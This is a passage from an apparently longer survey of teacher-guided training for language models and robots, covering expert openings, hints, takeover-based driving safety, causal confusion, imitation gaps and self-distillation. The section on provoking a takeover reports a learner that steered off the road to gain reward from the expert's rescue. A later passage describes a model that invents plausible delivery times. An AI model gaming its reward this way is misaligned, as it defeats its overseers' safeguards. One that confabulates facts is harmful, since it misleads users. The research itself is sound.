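For a language model, the teacher's part of the run can be the opening of a recorded solution, which the learner then completes. *BREAD* (2025) and Prefix-RFT, the method in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (2025), both use such openings. Like LUFFY, they address the problem of groups in which every attempt fails.

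Suppose a solution has ten steps and the learner gets each one right 60% of the time. It then solves the problem in 0.6% of attempts, and a group of eight attempts has about a 5% chance of containing a success. If the learner starts each attempt halfway through a correct solution, the group's chance rises to 48%. Prefix-RFT could therefore learn from problems that were too hard for reinforcement learning alone. It still needs a reliable way to check the final answer.

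A longer opening makes success more likely but leaves less for the learner to write. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, worked out how to balance the two. Their ideal training data would be correct solutions that the learner wrote unaided. If a failed continuation is replaced by the recorded solution, the KL divergence of the actual training data from this ideal is

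$$D = D_{\text{recorded}} - dS + (1-d)\log(1-d).$$

Here $D_{\text{recorded}}$ is the divergence when the learner trains on the recorded solution alone, $d$ is the chance that the learner completes the opening with a different correct solution, and $S$ is the negative log of the probability the learner gives to the rest of the recorded solution. The last term's magnitude is never more than about 0.37, so the best opening is roughly the one with the largest $dS$.

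Suppose a short opening gives $d = 0.05$ and $S = 80$, a medium one 0.3 and 40, and a long one 0.8 and 10. The products are 4, 12 and 8, so the medium opening is best, although the long one succeeds more than twice as often. The method of Wang, Agarwal and colleagues learns from the outcomes how much of a solution to reveal. With it, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 70% of the problems in five mathematics tests within 12 attempts, more than with any other method they tried, but its average accuracy per attempt was slightly lower than with the best method.

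### Hints and single tokens

When the teacher gives only a hint, the learner still writes the whole solution. Guide, the method in Nath, Lau and colleagues' *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025), adds a hint to the prompt only when every unaided attempt has failed. The learner then tries again, and Guide trains it on the new attempts as if the prompt had contained no hint. GPT-4o wrote the hints from human solutions and was told to suggest an approach without giving the solution away.

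To do this, Guide applies the usual correction for text that a different policy wrote, known as an importance weight. Here the different policy is the learner with the hint in view:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(x_t \mid q, x_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_t \mid q, h, x_{<t})}.$$

Both probabilities are for token $x_t$ after the question $q$ and the text so far, but only the bottom one includes the hint $h$. If the learner gave a token 60% with the hint but would give it 3% without, the weight is 0.05. If the hint made no difference, the weight is about 1. This discourages the learner from relying on a hint it won't have later. The drawback is that the step the hint supplied, which the learner most needs to learn, gets the weakest push. (Guide adjusts the weights further to lessen this.)

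Nath and colleagues also derive when hints speed up learning. Let $p$ be the learner's chance of solving a problem unaided and $k$ the number of attempts. For small updates, the extra improvement from hints is proportional to $p(1-p)^k$ if the other factors stay the same. With eight attempts, the extra improvement is largest when $p$ is about 11%, and it is zero when $p$ is zero. By this analysis, hints help most with problems the learner occasionally solves unaided and do little for problems it could never solve.

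In tests without hints, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Guide solved 82.7% of the problems in MATH500 on the first attempt. A version of reinforcement learning that discards groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail reached 80.8%. Across several mathematics tests, Guide's average gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was at most 4%.

The teacher can also help choose individual tokens. In MENTOR, the method of Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, each token of a guided attempt comes from the mixture

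$$(1-w_t)\,\pi_{\text{learner}} + w_t\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}.$$

The weight $w_t$ grows with the learner's uncertainty about the next token, measured by the entropy of its probabilities, up to a maximum of 1. The teacher therefore has the most influence where the solution could go several ways, and almost none on routine wording. Guided attempts count only when they earn more than the learner's average reward, and they count less as training goes on.

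### Does the learner find its own way there?

In *When All Rollouts Fail*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the main objection explicitly for language models, arguing that a learner practising from expert openings may not learn to reach the states those openings lead to from the original question. Their alternative, PICO, starts every attempt from the original question and keeps the attempt close to what the learner might have written unaided.

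In PICO, after a group of attempts has failed, a teacher given a correct solution lists its most likely tokens at each step. The learner chooses among those that are also high on its own list, in proportion to its own probabilities. If these tokens hold a share $Z$ of the learner's total probability, the KL divergence of this choice from the learner's normal behaviour is exactly $-\log Z$, or 0.69 when $Z = 0.5$. PICO lengthens the teacher's list until $Z$ passes a set minimum, and lets the learner choose freely if $Z$ never does. This produced correct solutions for up to 80% of the groups that had failed.

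The table shows average scores without any teacher. The first two columns cover six tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The third covers simulated household and science tasks.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | Agent tasks, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 27.9 | 31.8 | 67.5 |
| With whole expert solutions (LUFFY) | 29.8 | 33.6 | 69.4 |
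| With expert openings (Prefix-RFT) | 25.5 | 31.5 | 69.1 |
| With shared token choice (PICO) | 32.0 | 35.4 | 74.3 |

Expert openings lowered the smaller model's score on the six tests, which is consistent with the objection, but they made almost no difference to the larger model and helped with the agent tasks. These results are also for a rival method, which PICO's inventors ran themselves. A direct test would measure how often the trained learner writes a correct opening by itself, which can't be determined from average scores. A variant of PICO provides better evidence. When the teacher wrote the rescue solutions without the learner's restrictions, the smaller model's average on four mathematics tests fell from 37.2 to 33.8. This suggests that the learner gains more from a rescue that passes through states it could plausibly reach.

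### A guardian in the car

When a mistake can do damage, the teacher takes over to prevent it. In HG-DAgger, by Kelly and colleagues, a human driver decided when to take over. The system also learned a threshold for the policy's uncertainty, meant to predict the states in which the finished policy would be safe.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, replaced the person with a trained driving policy. At every step the learner proposes an action. If the expert's probability of choosing that action is below a set level, the expert drives instead. Peng and colleagues prove a limit on the expected danger during training that is proportional to the expert's own rate of unsafe actions, so an expert that often makes mistakes offers little protection. In their experiments, weaker experts led to more accidents during training and to worse learners.

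The learner trained on 100 simulated road scenes and was then tested without the guardian on 50 others. There were almost no collisions during training, but the learner and the guardian produced that result together. The table shows how each policy drove alone on the test scenes.

| Policy | Reached the destination | Safety cost per run (1 per collision) |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | 86% | 1.26 |
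| Learner trained with the guardian | 85% | 0.56 |
| Cloning | 57% | 0.13 |
| DAgger | 66% | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning with a collision penalty | 68% | 8.68 |

The learner had become nearly as capable as its teacher, and its safety did not depend on the guardian's presence. Cloning had a lower safety cost, but the cloned car averaged only 15 km/h, while the learner trained with the guardian averaged 27.5 km/h. In a small additional experiment with a human guardian, the learner reached 90% success after 15,000 steps, but it was tested on only one map, which it had also trained on.

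### Learning to provoke a takeover

The same study contains the strongest evidence for the objection. When Peng and colleagues left out the penalty for takeovers, the learner steered straight for the edge of the road, and the expert took over repeatedly during training. In tests without the expert, the learner never reached its destination.

This happens because the learner is credited with the reward for arriving even when the expert did the driving. Suppose arriving is worth one point, and the learner arrives in 60% of runs when it drives alone and the expert in 86%. If the learner does something dangerous at once, the expert takes over and the learner's expected reward rises from 0.6 points to 0.86. This is another example of recoverability, because a mistake seems to do little harm while the expert is there to repair it.

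Peng and colleagues' remedy is to limit takeovers while maximising reward. If the limit is $C$ per run, the learner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[\text{takeovers}] - C).$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises while takeovers exceed the limit and can fall again afterwards. In the example above, a penalty of 0.3 points would reduce the value of provoking a takeover to 0.56, so driving properly would become the better choice.

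A learner can pick up much of what the expert considers acceptable driving from the moments when the expert takes over. When Peng and colleagues removed the driving reward and trained the learner only to avoid takeovers, it still reached its destination in 79% of test runs. Learning from takeovers works only if the training data include what the learner did just before each one.

### Corrections on real robots

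*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms on tasks such as fitting memory cards and assembling a car dashboard. Training usually starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. A person watches the robot practise and corrects it with a hand controller. The only substantial reward is for completing the task, as judged by a trained image classifier.

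HIL-SERL builds on RLPD and keeps demonstrations and practice data in separate stores. Human corrections go into both, while the robot's own actions before and after a correction go only into the practice store. The learner can therefore learn that those actions failed without treating them as examples to copy.

Luo and colleagues report the same risk of misplaced credit as in the driving study. If people keep making long interventions that end in success, the learner overestimates how good its position was, and training can become unstable. They advise making short, specific corrections and letting the robot explore in between. People should also correct the robot less often as it improves, and in their experiments the corrections eventually stopped.

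When the robots worked alone afterwards, they succeeded in all 100 test runs of each separate task. A policy that fails 3% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all 100 runs of a task. The computer whose parts the robot had fitted also started up, so practice had not ruined its delicate components.

HG-DAgger, which gets no reward signal, averaged 54% success on the ten tasks where people intervened, after the same number of training runs as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections. Its success rate looked higher during training because people rescued many of the runs. HIL-SERL both practised for reward and kept the robot's own actions as training data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

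Corrections helped with some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the same reinforcement learning method succeeded in 48% of memory-card runs and none of the dashboard runs. It succeeded every time at flipping an object in a pan, but people had not intervened in that task anyway. The timing of a takeover also matters, since an early one hides what the mistake would have led to and a late one may come after the damage. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies timing as a key influence on how much a robot improves when it asks for help.

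### Demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts

In $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence combined all three kinds of data in a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then practises particular jobs, sometimes with a person ready to take over.

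A second network estimates how many steps remain until the job is done. If it predicts 100 steps, and after 50 steps it predicts another 80, the robot has lost 30 steps. During training, each action gets a "good" or "bad" label based on such gains and losses, and the policy learns to predict actions with the label as part of its input. When the robot is in use, the policy always receives the "good" label. Bad moves before a takeover can therefore stay in the training data as bad examples. Human corrections are always labelled "good", which assumes that the person knew what to do.

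A remaining weakness is that the second network learns from a mixture of human and robot behaviour, so its estimate for a difficult state may partly reflect what a person would achieve from there. Runs without human help counteract this.

With both practice and corrections, the robot completed more than twice as many jobs per hour when making espresso and when folding varied laundry. Failures fell by about half. The robot succeeded more than 90% of the time in every task except varied laundry, and it once made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

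Amin and colleagues argue that corrections alone would not have been enough, because taking over disrupts the run, even skilled operators correct inconsistently, and corrections do little to speed up slow movements. DAgger's theory does not account for these problems because it assumes that the expert always supplies the right action.

Two of the experiments used no corrections during practice. In ordinary T-shirt folding, the number of shirts folded per hour rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 attempts each. The other experiment targeted a single mistake, folding a shirt with the collar facing down. Every attempt started with the shirt in a position that often led the earlier policy to make this mistake. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. It learned this from the results of its own attempts, but only for one orange shirt in a fixed starting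 position.

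## What does the learner get wrong when it cannot see what the teacher sees or wants?

Physical Intelligence's robot may have learned to look for a shirt's collar, or only to make the movements that suit one orange shirt in one position. Both policies fit everything it practised, but they would behave differently on a blue shirt dropped at random. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that, in general, two settings of a network's weights can do equally well in training but behave differently elsewhere, and that the network's built-in tendencies and chance determine which one training produces.

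Language models have the same problem. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) trained models on documents about a charter of rules, then on flawless examples of following some of those rules. The models followed the other rules inconsistently. The ambiguity is most harmful when the recordings leave out what the teacher was reacting to.

### The brake light

A policy can learn to rely on a sign of the expert's action instead of its cause, a mistake called *causal confusion*. The best-known example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on, and drives badly. An identical network that can't see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians.

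Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, the light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous image, and the driver brakes for three seconds once a minute. The rule "do what the light shows" is wrong on only two images in 600, the ones where braking starts and ends. A network that looks for pedestrians may well make more mistakes. But when the light-following policy drives, the light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes and the light never comes on.

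With ten times as many recordings, the rule would still fail on one image in 300. A learner that fitted every image would have to find the real cause, so more data can help in principle. But if the light came on in the same image as the braking, the rule would never fail on a recording, however many there were. When de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in simple control tasks and Atari games, the cloned policies either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as before or never did.

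They also cite driving tests in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A cloned policy that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one that didn't. But when it drove the car, it covered little more than half the distance the other policy did and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with the other's 3.4, although collision counts varied a lot.

A few interactions can resolve ambiguities in the recordings, because a single drive past a pedestrian is enough to tell the two braking rules apart. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs hidden, then run it with different subsets hidden to see which versions earn the most reward. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 14 inputs and so 16,384 possible subsets. The method scores each input separately instead of testing every subset, and needed only tens of runs.

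The researchers can also ask the expert about states where the versions disagree. This took far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed hundreds for one task and tens of thousands for Hopper to earn similar rewards. Asking the expert didn't help in the Atari games, though. In all these tests, the researchers had added the misleading input themselves.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the causal diagnosis and treats the problem as distribution shift, which arises because the policy's past actions feed back into its input. It proposes measuring and correcting that shift directly. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) keeps the causal view and defines the target as what the expert would do if someone set the state from outside, for instance by switching on the brake light by hand. Both views require some information or assumption, beyond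 the recordings, about what happens when the learner acts.

### Two doors

The driver's reason for braking was at least visible through the windscreen. Sometimes the learner can't see the teacher's reason at all.

Suppose a corridor ends in two doors. Opening the safe one gains 1 point and opening the other, a trap, loses 2. Each door is equally likely to be the safe one, and checking which is safe loses 0.1 points. The teacher already knows, so it never checks and always scores 1. In the recordings it opens each door half the time.

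A learner that copies a perfect teacher without knowing what the teacher knows fits the recordings best by guessing. Guessing earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on average, which is worse than standing still, while checking first would earn 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's policy and the learner's best copy the *imitation gap*. They prove that, with ideal training, the copy is

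$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) \,\big|\, o\big],$$

where $o$ is the part of the state $s$ that the learner can see. The clone averages the teacher's actions over everything it can't see. Averaging "left" and "right" gives a coin toss, and since the teacher never checks, the average contains no checking either.

The clone may also waste time instead of taking risks. In another of their examples, the goal is at one end of a corridor, and the learner starts in the middle and can see only one step ahead. The teacher always walks straight to the goal, so the clone steps left or right at random until it sees an end. If the ends are ten steps away, the clone takes 81 steps on average to see one, whereas it would take nine if it kept walking in one direction.

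DAgger doesn't close this gap, because in front of the doors the teacher always gives a door as the label. The learner would never learn to check from these labels, though it could learn to use the result if it happened to check.

Practice for reward can teach that if the learner tries checking at least occasionally. Weihs and colleagues describe a case where cloning the teacher first makes this harder. One of four doors pays 1 point but needs a code. Of the other three, one pays 2 points and two lose 2, and only the teacher knows which one pays. The clone picks among those three at random and averages −0.67. To do better, it has to abandon what it copied and then guess the code, which has a one-in-a-million chance per random attempt if the code has six digits.

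Their method, ADVISOR, adjusts how much the learner imitates in each state. A second network predicts the teacher's action from the learner's observations alone. The learner mostly imitates where these predictions are accurate and mostly follows the reward elsewhere. In the two-door example, the KL divergence between the teacher's choice and the best prediction is log 2, or about 0.69, before the learner checks and zero afterwards. The learner would therefore rely more on reward when deciding whether to check, and more on the teacher after checking. ADVISOR did better than imitation, reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two on a set of navigation and coordination tasks.

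### When a guess becomes evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which an expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that box. A model trained to predict recordings of the expert correctly learns that the opened box contains the prize. When the model has to choose a box itself, it guesses, and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because it treats its own guess as evidence of what the expert knew.

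The mistake can persist even after bad results. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the learner pulls arm 3 at random and gets nothing. The probability that arm 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%.

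But if the expert had made that pull, it would be strong evidence that arm 3 is the best, because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm when it is the best. The missing payout lowers the odds by only a factor of three. A model that treats its own pull as the expert's therefore raises the probability that arm 3 is the best to 33%, and a second failure raises it to 50%. In one simulated run, the learner pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds although arm 1 was the best.

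Labels like DAgger's correct this by teaching the learner to treat only the results of its choices, not the choices themselves, as evidence about the best arm. Ortega and colleagues argue that without assumptions about what is hidden, no amount of recorded data or network capacity can generally replace such labels.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) tested a similar machine at different noise levels in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. In some settings, the learner trained only on recordings repeated its first guess for 2,000 steps and was right one time in five. A small change in the noise could determine whether it failed. Learners trained on their own runs matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The paper's proof assumes that the learner can work out the hidden fact from its history and recover from early mistakes, so it would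 not cover a trap door that ends the run.

The writer of a text may also know facts that the model can't see. For example, suppose a model is fine-tuned on a shop's chat logs, in which staff who could see the order records gave exact delivery times. Without access to the records, the model learns to state a plausible time instead of saying that it needs to look one up, because the staff never had to say that. Once it has written a time, it may continue as if someone who knew had written it. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the conversation itself reveals the hidden information, and more when the conversation leaves it ambiguous and the model can't find out.

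### A teacher that has seen the answer

In *on-policy self-distillation*, researchers create a difference in knowledge on purpose. Zhao, Xie and colleagues, in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, have a language model answer a mathematics problem $x$. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model with a worked solution $y^\star$ in its prompt. For each token of the learner's answer $\hat y$, training reduces

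$$D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y^\star, \hat y_{<n}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<n})\big).$$

Self-distillation is based on the idea that explaining a known solution is easier than finding one, so the model can teach itself without a larger teacher. On three sets of competition problems, it raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 43.4% for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 61.8% to 64.8% for one with 8 billion. Reinforcement learning reached 37.7% and 64.0%. It used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens per problem, while self-distillation used one of up to 1,024. The self-distillation figures are for the best of five saved versions, so they are slightly inflated.

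In those experiments the learner wrote its training answers with Qwen3's thinking mode off. With thinking mode on, the model reasons at length before answering. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that self-distillation with thinking on made all five models they tested worse, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. One 4-billion-parameter model lost about 6 points this way but none when it wrote its training answers without thinking.

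They also separated the effect of the solution from that of the teacher, using the model with 1.7 billion parameters as the learner:

| Teacher | Learner's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Larger model | 39.2% |
| Larger model shown the solution | 35.0% |
| Same model shown the solution | 30.8% |

The learner improved when it trained with the larger teacher, but got worse if that teacher was shown the solution. The harm appeared mainly when the learner could write very long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, self-distilled models did about as well as before or better.

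Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested whether showing the teacher the solution contributes to the gains at all. The largest lasting gains came when a teacher with thinking on taught a learner that was trained and tested with thinking off. A teacher that saw only the problem often did as well as one that saw the solution, or better. After 100 training steps, its 4-billion-parameter learner was 15 points ahead of the one whose teacher had seen the solution. Seeing the solution gave a small advantage after 20 steps, but it didn't last.

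With the solution, the teacher could solve problems it otherwise almost never solved, but it usually missed the learner's mistakes. When Qiu and Agarwal asked it to judge partial answers that already contained a mistake, it flagged only 13% to 25.5% of them.

Showing the teacher the solution doesn't always harm the learner. In thinking mode, the standard method lowered the Qwen3 models' accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points. A corrected method, which discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes only from the solution, raised it by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

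### Does the learner stop doubting?

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted ten words that often mark doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". On 100 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model used 182.5 of these words per answer when working alone and 8.8 when shown the full solution. The guided answers were much shorter, but the count per thousand tokens also fell by two thirds.

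The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of each kind and tested it without any solutions.

| Training answers | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 92.2% |
| Written without the solution | 51.0% | 40.0% | 90.9% |
| Written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 65.5% |

Every training answer was correct, so filtering out wrong answers would not have prevented the damage. The model had learned to write as if it already knew the answer. On-policy self-distillation with full solutions also cut the model's AIME'24 score by about 40%, while reinforcement learning raised it slightly.

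The loss of doubt matches the two-door example, where the clone is completely unsure which door to open but never checks. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the best possible learner matches the teacher averaged over the solutions the teacher might have seen, and predicts that this can make the learner less certain about the next token. The learner can still write fewer words of doubt, because a teacher that has seen the solution rarely needs to write "wait", whatever the solution is, so the averaging removes the checking without removing the uncertainty.

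Kaur and colleagues saw this in the scores for individual tokens. In one answer that ended correctly, the teacher that had been shown the solution heavily penalised the word "but" where the learner began to reconsider. After training, the number of verifying words per thousand tokens fell by 17% across the five models, hedging words by 4% and backtracking words by 2%. Kaur and colleagues do not claim that these modest changes caused the loss of accuracy.

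Kim and colleagues tested the cause more directly by penalising doubt words during ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. The penalty also shortened the answers, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of losing doubt words from the effect of losing reasoning. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), however, reports that showing the teacher only the final answer lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 points even though the learner's answers became longer. Showing the teacher the solution to an unrelated problem worked better.

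The harm also depends on how unfamiliar the test questions are. Self-distillation has done well in chemistry, where training and testing share the same six question types, and on a coding benchmark that used the same 131 problems for both. Kim and colleagues found the harm when they trained on 14,000 varied mathematics problems and tested on new ones. Expressing doubt may be necessary on new types of question, even if it wastes tokens on familiar ones.

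### The misleading partner

Practice for reward may not correct all of these mistakes, and an experiment by Shah and colleagues shows why. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing it for each wrong one. During training it often had a partner that knew the order. The reward depended only on the agent's own visits, and the partner sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order.

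The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept losing reward, even though its input included the rewards it had just received. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. It still navigated the obstacles skilfully, whereas it got stuck when the researchers turned its view upside down.

Shah and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The reward was correct, but "follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in the right order" earned the same reward whenever the partner was present, so practice did not favour the second. Shah and colleagues did not build this failure on purpose, unlike many of their other examples, but one agent isn't enough to show how common such failures are.

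### What would expose each mistake?

A mistake shows up in training only if the learner reaches a state where the wrong policy and the right one act differently, and gets a signal that distinguishes the two.

| Mistake | Teacher labels on the learner's own runs | Practice for reward |
|---|---|---|
| Braking only when the light is on | Expose it, because the teacher brakes while the light is off | Exposes it if collisions cost reward |
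| Guessing between the doors | Do not teach checking, because the teacher never checks | Teaches checking if the learner tries it |
| Treating its own guess as the expert's | Expose it, because the teacher's choice differs | Exposes it if bad guesses cost reward |
| Following a misleading partner | Expose it only if some partners mislead | Exposes it only if some partners mislead |

In the door example, the learner should therefore get some practice for reward before cloning makes it too unlikely to check, or the teacher should demonstrate as if it didn't know the answer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, adds that hidden information can help when the learner can later reconstruct it for itself, but does harm when the learner has to presuppose it.

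For language models, practice for reward seems to preserve doubt where it is useful. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, it slightly increased one model's use of doubt words and reduced another's, and neither model lost much accuracy on unfamiliar problems. The reward came from checking final answers. A reward learned from human preferences may bring the confusion back, since the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study in which such rewards relied on misleading cues in three robot tasks, even with many comparisons.

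Shah and colleagues relay a suggestion for dealing with the misleading partner, which is to train the agent with a wider range of partners. In two simpler games, more varied training removed a similar fault. But someone has to think of the variation beforehand, and a team that had only used reliable partners might not think to include an unreliable one.

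## Can the teacher be trusted in states only the learner reaches?

The misleading partner did harm because the agent had learned to follow partners that were always right. A language-model teacher can have a similar weakness. Its developers mostly train and test it on answers it writes itself, but in on-policy distillation it scores answers from the learner, a weaker model. This removes the learner's distribution shift but creates one for the teacher.

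### A slip in line two

A teacher may give a step a high probability only because it follows from an earlier mistake, and in a long solution this can happen many times. Suppose the learner needs to compute 17 × 24 in the second line and writes 418 instead of 408. The teacher penalises the wrong digit. In the next line the learner halves the number, and the teacher gives the result, 209, a high probability. The remaining fifty lines may all score well and still lead to a wrong answer.

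A better teacher would give some probability to a phrase like "wait, let me check that". *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes the teacher's probabilities after a mistake as a mixture of continuations that stay consistent with the error and continuations that turn back to correct it. The effect on the learner depends on how this mixture compares with the learner's own. Suppose the learner turns back 5% of the time. The table gives the score for each choice, which is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the learner's.

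| Teacher turns back | Score for carrying on | Score for turning back |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | −0.31 | +1.79 |
| 1% of the time | +0.04 | −1.61 |

The teacher in the top row makes the learner correct itself more often. The teacher in the bottom row trains the learner to stop making the few corrections it used to make, even if that teacher rarely makes mistakes when acting alone.

DAgger's guarantee also depends on how well the expert can recover from the states the learner reaches. If the expert recovers poorly, the recoverability constant $u$ is large and the guarantee is weak, even if the learner copies the expert well.

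### Handing over halfway

One way to test a teacher is to cut off a learner's solution partway and let the teacher finish it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Meet Students Where They Are*, using five sets of competition mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B was the teacher for Qwen3-4B-Base, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was the teacher for the 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same family.

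| Share written by the learner | Qwen3-4B finishes correctly | DeepSeek 7B finishes correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 46.6% |
| 25% | 32.8% | 40.3% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 36.5% |
| All | 12.5% | 29.6% |

A learner finishing its own half-written solutions is writing as usual, so its accuracy is the same wherever they are cut off. The bottom row therefore shows the accuracy at which the teacher adds nothing. The DeepSeek teacher's lead over its learner shrinks from 17 points to 7.

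By the same reasoning, Qwen3-4B would finish its own half-written solutions correctly about 61% of the time, so length alone can't explain the fall. But Zhang and colleagues did not try text from a third model, so it's unclear whether any unfamiliar text would cause the same fall.

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on learner answers of more than 16,000 tokens. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than when the learner carried on. When it took over after 16,000 tokens, the advantage was 2 points. The learner is probably stuck in many answers that long, so the decline may be more gradual on ordinary answers. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a marked decline on learner answers that end up wrong.

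The teacher's scores do little to show when it is unreliable. *Knowing When to Teach* (2026), a study of reasoning in several languages, found that teacher and learner agreed more about the next token as answers went on, even as the teacher became less able to reach the right result. A high score late in an answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer will reach the right result.

One response is to use only the teacher's scores for the early part of each answer. *O$^2$PD* (2026) trains on the first 20%. Li and colleagues compared several length limits and got the best results at 3,000 and 7,000 tokens. Training became unstable at 10,000 and 15,000, and in the 15,000-token run the instability began at the ends of answers and spread towards their beginnings. However, using only early scores leaves the learner without guidance in late states, where its earlier mistakes have had the most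 time to compound.

Zhang and colleagues retrained the teacher instead. Before teaching, it practised finishing the learner's partial solutions and was rewarded for correct final answers. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, improved from 28.9% to 49.9% accuracy when continuing from the halfway point, but fell from 61.0% to 54.4% when working alone. Its learner still reached 35.3%, compared with 31.5% under the original teacher. When the teacher got the same amount of extra practice on whole problems, its learner reached only 32.0%.

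### Agreement without accuracy

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, found faults in the usual form of on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores only the token the learner wrote. Their learner was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and their teacher was OpenThinker3-7B, a fine-tuned version of the same model. Most tokens got a negative score, so the few positive ones, which could be filler, had an outsized influence. The teacher also kept rewarding tokens after the learner had begun to repeat itself. The two models sometimes split the same text into different tokens, which led the teacher to penalise a harmless formatting marker.

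Standard distillation raised the learner's average on five mathematics tests from 28.2% to 36.4%. Ignoring the mismatched markers raised it to 40.7%. Fu and colleagues' method, which compares the two models' probabilities over all the teacher's most likely tokens, reached 41.7%, so ignoring the markers was enough to achieve most of the improvement over standard distillation. When training alternated between mathematics and simulated household tasks, ignoring the markers added only 1.8 points in mathematics, while Fu and colleagues' method added 6.9.

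Repetition is the most striking of these faults. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the share of a learner's answers containing a loop, on a fixed set of mathematics problems, rose from 16.8% before distillation to 48.4% afterwards. One learner repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. When the teacher was given such loops to continue, it kept repeating them in 93% of cases. Each repetition makes the next one easier for both models to predict, so the loss falls even though the answer has become worthless. After 16 repetitions, the KL divergence between the two models was 63 times smaller.

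Agreement with the teacher can also mislead in less extreme cases. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on problems it often got wrong, with a 4-billion-parameter teacher in most of the tests. The learner moved closer to the teacher but lost accuracy in all eight configurations they counted. Chance is harder to rule out than eight losses out of eight would suggest, because the results are not fully independent and the main test has only 30 problems. The untrained learner scored 46.7% on that test once and 40.0% twice. A simple bug is unlikely, because the same software improved a weaker learner on easier problems, from 43.6% to 48.2%.

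### Two conditions for success

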